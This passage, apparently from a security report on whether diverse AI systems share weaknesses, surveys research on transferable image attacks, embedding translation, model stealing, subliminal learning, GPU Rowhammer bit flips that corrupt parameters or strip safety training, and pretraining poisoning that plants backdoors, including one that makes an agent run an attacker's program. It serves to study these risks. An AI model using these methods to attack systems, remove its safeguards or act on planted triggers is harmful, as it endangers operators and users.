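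### Making a model see the wrong thing

Image attacks spread much more easily when the attacker only wants a model to misdescribe a picture. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered images so that models would describe a different scene. They used three open vision encoders as surrogates and never queried the targets while building the attack. It succeeded 77% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models, with rates of 77% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 81% on Gemini 3.1. One altered picture led six commercial models to describe a market that wasn't there.

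This fits the idea that attacks spread through patterns that models have learned to treat alike. Every vision-language model has to recognise a market, whichever encoder it uses, but training does not teach models to stop refusing when they see a particular pattern of pixels. Nie and colleagues measured similarity with CKA and found that the late layers of their surrogates' encoders resembled those of two open target models. Sometimes the layers that matched best came before the last one, and using several late layers made the attack more successful than earlier methods that used only the final layer. They could not compare layers in the commercial models.

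Differences between projectors therefore offer little protection against an attacker who wants to change what a model detects in an image. Nie and colleagues used the same method to get unsafe images past content moderation, and letting the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent this.

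## Translating and copying another model's representations

Image jailbreaks may fail to transfer between models because each model's representations use different coordinates. This protects a system only until an attacker works out how its coordinates correspond to those of a model the attacker can inspect. That should be easier if the two models' representations have the same structure.

### Do models converge?

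*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks increasingly represent the world alike, even when they train on different data, for different tasks, or on pictures instead of text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, so a model that learns enough from either should arrive at the same underlying statistics.

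Huh and colleagues compare two models by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both, as Angell and colleagues did, and averaging the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another closely, while the weaker ones varied more. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

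However, the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours in a set of 1,024 pairs, so the resemblance is real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world, for models that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The ideal representation f then satisfies

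f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b close together. If apples and trees appear together three times as often as chance predicts, the first term is log 3. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the words appear together just as often as the pictures do, so a text model and a vision model learn the same values.

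Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. More detailed captions did make the representations of the two kinds of model more similar. Huh and colleagues also limit the hypothesis to models that perform many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts of its own.

The equation fixes only the dot products between representations, so two models could converge completely in this sense and still differ by a rotation.

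### What later measurements found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence between models came from how researchers measured it. Measures such as CKA, which compare all the inputs at once, give unrelated models a positive score when their representations contain many numbers relative to the number of test inputs. Larger models have longer representations, so they look more alike. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, the extra layers create more chances of a high score by luck.

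To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and s is the real score, then

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative results counted as zero. A real score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but 0.56 if τ is only 0.1.

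Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more similar in which inputs are close to each other, but not in how far apart the inputs are.

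Part of that conclusion is in dispute, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating the best match over many layers can itself remove the trend. Models may therefore still be converging in the broader sense.

Neighbour overlap results can also depend on the size of the test set. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the test set from 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to about a million, the link between a language model's ability and its alignment with a vision model weakened. This may be because any two models will group together the few dogs in a small set, but in a set with thousands of dogs, they must agree on which dogs are most alike.

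*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But vision and language models still resembled each other much less than two models of the same kind did. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

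Most of this dispute is about pictures and text, but an attacker usually wants to relate two language models, which resemble each other more closely. Even for language models, a high neighbour overlap only suggests that translation is possible, and the attacker still has to find the translation.

### Translating embeddings without matching examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found such translations for text embedding models. These models turn a whole passage into one list of numbers, called an embedding, and give passages with similar meanings similar lists. Many search systems store their documents in this form.

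Suppose an attacker steals a database of embeddings but not the documents behind them. The attacker cannot query the model that produced the embeddings and knows only something general about the documents, such as that they are in English, but can run a different embedding model on any text. Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows none of the stolen documents, and so can't simply compare the two models' embeddings of the same document.

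The overall pattern of the embeddings may still make translation possible. The task is like aligning two unlabelled maps of one country, where each map shows a different sample of houses and one is rotated. The dense areas on both maps mark the same cities, so we can turn one map until the patterns match. This works as long as the patterns match in only one orientation.

The method, vec2vec, trains a network to convert embeddings from either model into a shared form and then into the other model's coordinates. Let F₁ translate from the unknown model to the known one, and F₂ translate back. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

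total loss = distribution + reconstruction + cycle + pairs

For the distribution term, additional networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings they can't distinguish. This makes the translations look right as a group, but a translator could still put texts about cats where texts about dogs belong. The reconstruction term penalizes changes to an embedding when it is converted into the shared form and back to its own coordinates. The cycle term, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², penalizes changes when it is translated to the other model's coordinates and back. The pairs term penalizes changes in the dot product between any two embeddings, so that texts that were close stay close after translation.

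In an experiment with one pair of models, the full method matched 91% of texts correctly. Without the pairs term, the cycle term or the part of the distribution term that acts on the shared form, it matched almost none.

### How accurate the translations were

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, using different texts for each model. The texts came from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, they checked whether each translated embedding was closer to the target model's embedding of the same text than to any other in a batch of 8,192 (or 800 for tweets). The table gives the range of success rates across pairs of embedding models with the same or different backbones (pretrained networks).

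| Test texts | Different backbones | Same backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% | 46–100% |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP | 0–72% | – |

On the Wikipedia texts, untranslated embeddings matched at least 99% of the time when the models shared a backbone, but did no better than guessing when their backbones differed.

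The translators did much worse on medical records, which contain language that rarely appears in Wikipedia. They also did poorly with CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, and failed almost completely for two of the five text models paired with it. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

Cosine similarity can make a translation look better than it is. For one pair of models, a method simpler than vec2vec produced translations with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct embeddings, yet matched essentially none of the texts. Vec2vec's cosine similarity for the same pair was only 0.87, but it matched 95% of the texts.

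### What the translations revealed

A translated embedding is useful to an attacker if it reveals something about the hidden document. Jha and colleagues compared each tweet's translated embedding with the names of 19 topics and chose the closest. They picked a correct topic 24–38% of the time, about as often as with the known model's own embeddings of the tweets.

For medical records, the researchers listed the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, that were closest to each record and counted a success if at least one was right. When the two models had different backbones, translation succeeded for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation. Full access to one model would have raised this to 76–100%. When the models had the same backbone, translation gave worse results than no translation in all six cases.

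They also used an existing tool to reconstruct text from the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails. The reconstructions were rough but included names, dates and financial details.

Keeping an embedding model secret therefore gives its stored data limited protection. However, the attacker needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, a translator trained on 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model matched 81% of texts, but one trained on 10,000 matched 1%. The attacker must also train a new translator for each pair of models, so this is procedure transfer. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses only linear transformations.

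These experiments involved reading stored data and did not make any model misbehave. A translation could give an attacker the missing rotation for an attack on another model's internal representation, but the attacker would still need a way to change that representation from outside the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can query a system may be able to copy part of the model itself. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed this for simple models in 2016, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A logistic regression model with d inputs gives a probability p, where

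log [p / (1 − p)] = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees the probability p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown parameters. For images of 784 pixels, 785 suitable queries are enough to solve for all the parameters. Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML almost exactly. Hiding the probabilities made copying harder but did not prevent it.

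Large language models have far too many parameters for this, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). This layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects enough of these lists can count the directions to find h, then recover the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

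The attack cost under $20 for two small OpenAI models. Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack left all the earlier layers unknown, so it came far from copying a whole model.

Distillation needs only the target's ordinary answers, so it is hard to block without also restricting customers. It does not try to recover the target's original parameters. Angell and colleagues used distillation to make a surrogate more useful for building jailbreaks. In *AI #193*, from late 2026, the blogger thezvi described fraudulent distillation as massive and named the model Astra as its new favourite target.

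An attacker with a copy of a model can compute gradients, which the original system hides, and can make unlimited attempts without the target's owner seeing them. But a copy that imitates the model's answers does not include any separate filters around the model. Similar behaviour also does not guarantee similar weaknesses. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an extra stage of training could stop image jailbreaks from transferring even between models that started out identical.

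### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that the teacher's answers don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment, in which they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats, and the student sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

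The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. It applies when the teacher and student start from the same parameters, the teacher takes one small training step, and the student then takes a small step towards copying the teacher's outputs. The student's step cannot move it away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on.

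To see why, call the teacher's change in parameters Δ. Let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each parameter on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student tries to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with the teacher's change is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is a squared length and so cannot be negative.

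In a model with two parameters, a and b, fondness for cats might depend on a, and number sequences on a + b. If training raises the teacher's a by 0.1, its a + b also rises by 0.1. A student that starts with the same parameter values can match the teacher's new number sequences most directly by raising both parameters by 0.05, which also raises its fondness for cats. In a model whose number sequences depended on b − a instead, matching the same rise in this way would lower a, so the trait would not carry over.

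The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes many, so experiments are needed to show how far the effect goes. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If the paper is right, the danger depends on the training method as well as the base model. This is hard to test with the GPT results because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' models.

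The base model matters for diversity in two ways. Companies that build on the same base model and train on each other's outputs could spread a hidden flaw that no data filter would find. An attacker who distils a target into a model with a different base may copy its ordinary behaviour but miss some of its hidden traits.

### How readable a single network has become

An attacker who has a model's parameters could try to understand how it works. Until recently this looked hard, because individual neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers, each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate a network's activity into more meaningful features.

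Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this second model is often unnecessary. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as one job.

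In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the model that the earlier project studied, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

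A stricter test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that input text alone can give some control over a neuron, which an attacker would want, but activating one neuron is much easier than making a model obey a harmful request.

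Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in November by studying what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the same name, "John", for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

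Understanding neurons one at a time may not explain the whole network. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Hindustan Times that neurons with harmless meanings could together form part of a dangerous plan. Most of the tests also used open models. The forum writer testingthewaters notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures.

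### From reading one model to reading many

For an attacker facing many different systems, the important question is how much each additional one costs. If developing a method costs F and applying it to each target costs c, then attacking N targets costs

F + N × c

For exact copies of one model, the cost of attacking each additional target, c, is close to zero after the first success. Diversity raises c but doesn't change the one-time cost, F, so it protects best when most of the work is specific to one target. Suppose F is $1 million. If each target costs $100,000, attacking 1,000 targets costs $101 million in total. If automation cuts the cost per target to $2,000, the total falls to $3 million.

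Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so a researcher can trace that computation without training an autoencoder for every new model. AI agents can also do much of the describing, as in the experiments of Tigges and colleagues.

Describing every neuron in a separately trained model still takes work. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and leading models have millions. If each description cost one cent, describing them all would cost about $3,000 for GPT-2 XL and $100,000 for a model with 10 million neurons. The attacker would have to pay this again for each separately trained model, unless descriptions carry over from one model to another. Some descriptions may carry over, since Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same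 patterns in several vision models.

Descriptions should carry over best between models built on the same base model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that further training reuses functions that neurons had in the base model. Comparing a model's neurons with those of its base helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and the test cases included subliminal learning. An attacker could similarly study a public base model once and then examine only what each company changed.

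All of this requires the parameters, which companies with closed models keep secret. Without them, the attacker has to work from a copy or from the system's answers. Secrecy still makes each target harder to attack, but it protects a company's own training much better than it protects a base model that anyone can download.

Retraining the Go adversary to attack a second program took less than a fifth of the original computing, which gives a rough idea of how much less computing a second target can require. But the adversary's strategy already suited both programs, so the reduction would probably be smaller for systems with less in common.

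## Hardware faults that corrupt a model's parameters

A weakness in memory chips can let an attacker's program directly change the parameters of a model on the same computer. The attacker may not need to understand the model, or even send it an input.

Computer memory stores each bit (a 0 or a 1) as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory restores every row many times a second. Opening a row to read it makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program opens the same row thousands of times before the next restoration, a bit in a neighbouring row can change. Researchers call this change a *bit flip* and the effect that causes it *Rowhammer*. The program never writes to the data it corrupts, so the usual limits on where each program may write do not stop it.

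While a model serves users, its parameters stay in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), so one flipped bit there can affect every answer until someone reloads the parameters. Some cloud services let several customers take turns on one GPU, which can put an attacker's data next to another customer's model in memory.

### One flip, five ruined models

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced Rowhammer on a separate graphics card for the first time, about a decade after it became a known problem in ordinary computer memory. They tested three NVIDIA GPUs. They found eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked on the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found none on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

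They then used four of the A6000's flips against five image classifiers with different architectures, all of which stored their parameters as 16-bit numbers. They tried each flip on 50 different parameters in each classifier and reported the worst result. Two of the flips cut the accuracy of all five classifiers, originally between 57% and 80%, to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The other two flips changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

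Reporting the worst of 50 attempts overstates how reliable a single attempt would be, but the attacker needed far fewer than 50. With one of the harmful flips, the classifiers had lost an average of 20% of their accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight.

### Why a single bit matters so much

The difference between the harmful and harmless flips comes from how computers store numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction m. Apart from a few special cases, its value is

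± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so E is 14, or 01110 in binary, and m is 0. Flipping the first exponent bit changes E to 11110, or 30, so the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

The same flip multiplies almost any parameter smaller than 1 by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Most trained parameters are well below 1. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results, so one enormous parameter can outweigh all the others and make the neuron send a meaningless number through the rest of the network, whatever the picture shows.

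The two harmless flips hit fraction bits. One would change 0.5 to about 0.5005 and the other to about 0.531, and a network can easily tolerate errors of that size.

An attacker can therefore do crude damage by knowing how the model stores its numbers and almost nothing about what it has learned. One bit in every 16 is a top exponent bit. In an earlier simulation by Hong and colleagues, cited in the GPUHammer study, almost half of a network's parameters were vulnerable to a flip of this kind of bit. Training the five classifiers on different data would not have protected them, because their parameters would still have been small numbers in the same format.

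Storing parameters as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers would help more, because it limits the damage a flipped bit can do. The researchers found no flip that reached the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, though they thought a longer search would probably find one. The 8-bit format stores each parameter as a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a fixed step. If the largest parameter in a layer is 1 and the format stores it as 127, then 3 stands for about 0.024. Flipping the top bit turns 3 into −125, or about −0.98. This error is large, but the new value is no larger in magnitude than parameters the layer already had, so the attacker has to choose the bit more carefully.

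### Choosing the bit, and reusing the choice

How carefully an attacker must choose which bits to flip depends on the model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, simulated flipping one bit at a time in 8-bit versions of three open language models. They used five published methods, each of which picked 64 bits likely to do damage. On Llama 2, every bit picked by the best method, which uses sample text, reduced the model's accuracy by at least a tenth, while none of the bits picked by one method that needs no sample text did.

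They also tried the same positions, without searching again, in three vision-language models built on each of these base language models. Further training may have changed the parameters taken from the base. The table gives results for the most damaging method on each base.

| Base model | Bits that at least halved the language model's accuracy | Bits that at least halved the vision-language models' accuracy |
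|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 of 64 | 62–63 of 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 of 64 | 5–6 of 64 |

The single-bit result for Llama 2 is misleading. The language models took a test with four possible answers per question, and Llama 2 originally got 47% right. Pure guessing would score about 25%, which would reduce its accuracy by slightly less than half.

An attacker can therefore study a public base model and reuse the results on products built from it, at least when the base is Llama 2 or Mistral. Gemma was much harder to damage. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models differ in the unusually large values inside their networks, but they did not test this.

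They also did not test models with different bases. There is less reason to expect the same positions to matter in those models, because nothing in separate training causes the same function to end up in the same place in two networks. A new search of each model might still succeed, since *SBFA* (2025) found that flipping one well-chosen bit could reduce a language model's accuracy to nearly zero, and that such bits were spread over many layers and types of parameter.

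### Making a model misbehave in a chosen way

If a model produces nonsense, someone will soon notice. An attacker who wants the model to keep working normally except in one respect needs to know far more about its parameters.

*PrisonBreak* (2024) reports that flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits was enough to undo the safety training of open language models. Vicuna models needed 5 to 20 flips, while Llama, Tulu and Qwen models needed 13 to 25. Model size made no clear difference. The overview in *TFL* (2026) describes another attack, SilentStriker, which makes a model's answers wrong but keeps them fluent.

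Separate training is a real obstacle to this kind of attack because the attacker has to obtain each model's parameters and work out which bits to change. A distilled copy would be a poor substitute because its parameters differ from the original's.

The attacker must also be able to flip the chosen bits in the hardware. The GPUHammer study produced eight flips, or about one in every 540 million bits. At that rate, an attacker would need extraordinary luck to change even five particular bits. *PrisonBreak*, however, assumed that Rowhammer could flip any of the chosen bits.

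### From random flips to control of the computer

That obstacle shrank quickly in 2026. Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA GPUs from two generations in *GDDRHammer* and found that nearly all the A6000 cards were vulnerable. These cards averaged 129 flips in each section of memory, compared with two in the earlier study. A third group's attack, GeForge, produced 1,171 flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). In August, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. The rate on the A6000 was about one bit in 75,000.

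The newer attacks also target the tables in a GPU's memory that control which parts of memory each program can use. These tables are more valuable to an attacker than a model's parameters, because an attacker's program can gain access to the whole memory by flipping a bit in its own table. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this on an A6000 and then took control of the host computer.

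An attacker who can read and write a model's parameters could change any bit they choose, without depending on which memory cells happen to flip. They could copy the parameters, search the copy for the changes they want, and write those changes into the original. They would still have to repeat the search for each separately trained model.

Attackers could also change the code that models run instead of their parameters. The GPUBreach team changed a single instruction in the GPU's copy of an NVIDIA mathematics library that AI programs use. They found the instruction by experimenting on one image classifier, but changing it cut the accuracy of that classifier and four others to about 0.1%. The five had different architectures and parameters but relied on the same code, as do models that share any other flawed software.

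### Theft from a shared GPU

Access to a GPU's memory also exposes other customers' data stored there. GPUBreach recovered another program's secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts and copied parameters from a running language model. Stolen parameters give an attacker white-box access to a model that was meant to be closed.

Attackers can steal some data without flipping bits. In a *side-channel attack*, a program infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes when two programs compete for the same hardware. The GPUBreach paper lists earlier side-channel attacks on GPUs that revealed model parameters or the contents of a user's screen. Other attacks read data that a previous program had left in GPU memory, including the outputs of machine-learning models.

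All these leaks come from the way programs share a chip, so a company's model can leak whether the company trained it from scratch on private data or downloaded it from a public source.

### Error correction and NVIDIA's response

Many GPUs can use *error-correcting memory* (ECC), which stores extra bits with each small block of data. On these workstation cards, ECC can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. It would have stopped the GPUHammer attack, which never flipped more than one bit in a block. But ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the researchers' tests and uses about 6% of the memory, so operators often leave it off. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that left it off by default on some cards. NVIDIA advised customers to use ECC when it confirmed the GPUHammer findings in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

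A year later, the GPUThor attack flipped so many bits that two or three were sometimes in the same block. With ECC on, attacking four sections of an A6000's memory caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. These errors occurred about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the GPU. In one other case, ECC treated three wrong bits as a single error and changed a fourth bit without raising an alarm. The researchers showed that an attacker could use either kind of error to take over the host computer.

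NVIDIA responded with a new notice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, operators should supplement ECC by restricting which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, watching for unusual errors and reviewing how customers share GPUs. Updating the driver, the software through which a computer controls its GPU, does not fully solve the problem. Nor does restricting access to host memory, since the GPUThor researchers used the undetected error to bypass that restriction. They say a full fix needs new hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

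These are all laboratory results. Sims wrote earlier in 2026, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack in the wild.

### Diversity in chips, memory, drivers and operators

Separate training makes precise manipulation harder but doesn't prevent crude damage or theft. The differences that help against these are in the hardware and in how people run it.

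The type of chip and memory matters. GPUThor found no bit flips on several other NVIDIA GPUs, including the RTX 4090, the A30 and newer versions of the workstation cards. Those GPUs may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has found yet, since the known rate on the A6000 rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year.

Two cards of the same model also differ, because each has its own weak memory cells. An attacker can reuse the same procedure on every card but must search each new one for its weak cells. That search has become fast. With ECC off, taking over an A6000 took about 22 hours using the GPUHammer method and about one minute using GPUThor. With ECC on, the preparation alone took about four days. Switching on ECC therefore adds much more to the attacker's time per card than the natural differences between cards do.

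Different chips may still run the same driver. The last step of the GPUBreach attack exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver and worked across a wide range of driver versions. That step also worked on two other GPU models when the researchers simulated the bit flips they could not produce on them. An operator with several kinds of NVIDIA GPU could therefore have the same weakness in all of them.

GPU operators decide whether to turn on ECC and whether strangers may share a GPU, so two AI companies that rent from the same cloud provider may have the same exposure, however differently they trained their models.

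There is little variety among GPU suppliers. The GPUHammer paper cites a market share of almost 90% for NVIDIA. If two companies each had an independent 90% chance of using NVIDIA GPUs, both would use them 81% of the time. That figure overstates how many systems share the Rowhammer weakness, because the demonstrated bit flips are on workstation and consumer cards, while many data-centre GPUs use a type of memory that has so far resisted these attacks. It is a better guide to how many systems share NVIDIA's drivers and libraries.

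## Compromised data, software and base models

Companies that train their own models on different chips may still collect text from the same websites, run the same software and start from the same base model. An attacker who corrupts one of these shared inputs can reach many systems without attacking any of them directly.

### The same poisoned text in several training sets

An attacker can *poison* a training set by adding harmful examples to it, often to plant a *backdoor*. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests may miss it because the model otherwise behaves normally.

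Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training language models from scratch. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and used three random starts for each combination, for 72 models in all.

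The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the backdoor failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

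Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they planted a backdoor that switched an open model's output from English to German. The same was true when they poisoned the data for further training of Llama 3.1 8B so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

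These models had different sizes, random initializations and amounts of clean text, yet the same documents gave them all the same backdoor. If two companies trained on the same poisoned pages, both of their models would therefore probably have the backdoor, and the same trigger would work on both. The attacker needs no surrogate model, because they choose the weakness in advance instead of searching for one that the models happen to share.

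Differences in how companies collect text protect against poisoning less than we might expect. Suppose each company keeps a random fifth of the web pages it finds. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in one company's training set has to publish about 1,250. About 250 of them would also end up in every other company's set, even though each company kept a different fifth. To stop the attack, a company needs sources or filters that exclude the attacker's pages altogether.

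Many companies use the same data sources. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites evidence that attackers can cheaply tamper with widely collected material such as Wikipedia and LAION, a dataset of captioned images. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple and says they trigger low-stakes behaviours, such as writing gibberish. Training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and they considered earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

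A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the models' architecture or later training.

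The table shows how often the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear naturally on that company's computers. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
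| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A backdoor planted in the first stage of training can therefore survive the later stages. The rates look high because they allow 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% rate. But an agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

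Without the trigger, the poisoned models ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

The attack used about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. The largest model still sometimes ran the command when poisoned text made up only 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those 250 documents. A harmful backdoor may need much more poisoned text to work reliably than one that makes a model output gibberish. All three models used the same general design and web text, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work across more varied systems.

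Different architectures and random initializations offer little protection against poisoned training text. Different data sources offer more, and they also help an operator notice the problem. If two agents trained on separate sources receive the same task and only one tries to run a strange program, the operator can stop and investigate. This comparison wouldn't reveal a backdoor that both agents share, because they would behave the same way.

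A developer can sign a dataset so that others can check whether anyone has altered it since, but a signature does not protect against poison that was already there. A record of where each document came from is more useful, because once someone identifies a bad source, every company with such records can find and remove its pages. Models already trained on those pages would still need retraining or repair.

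### One unsafe piece of code in several projects

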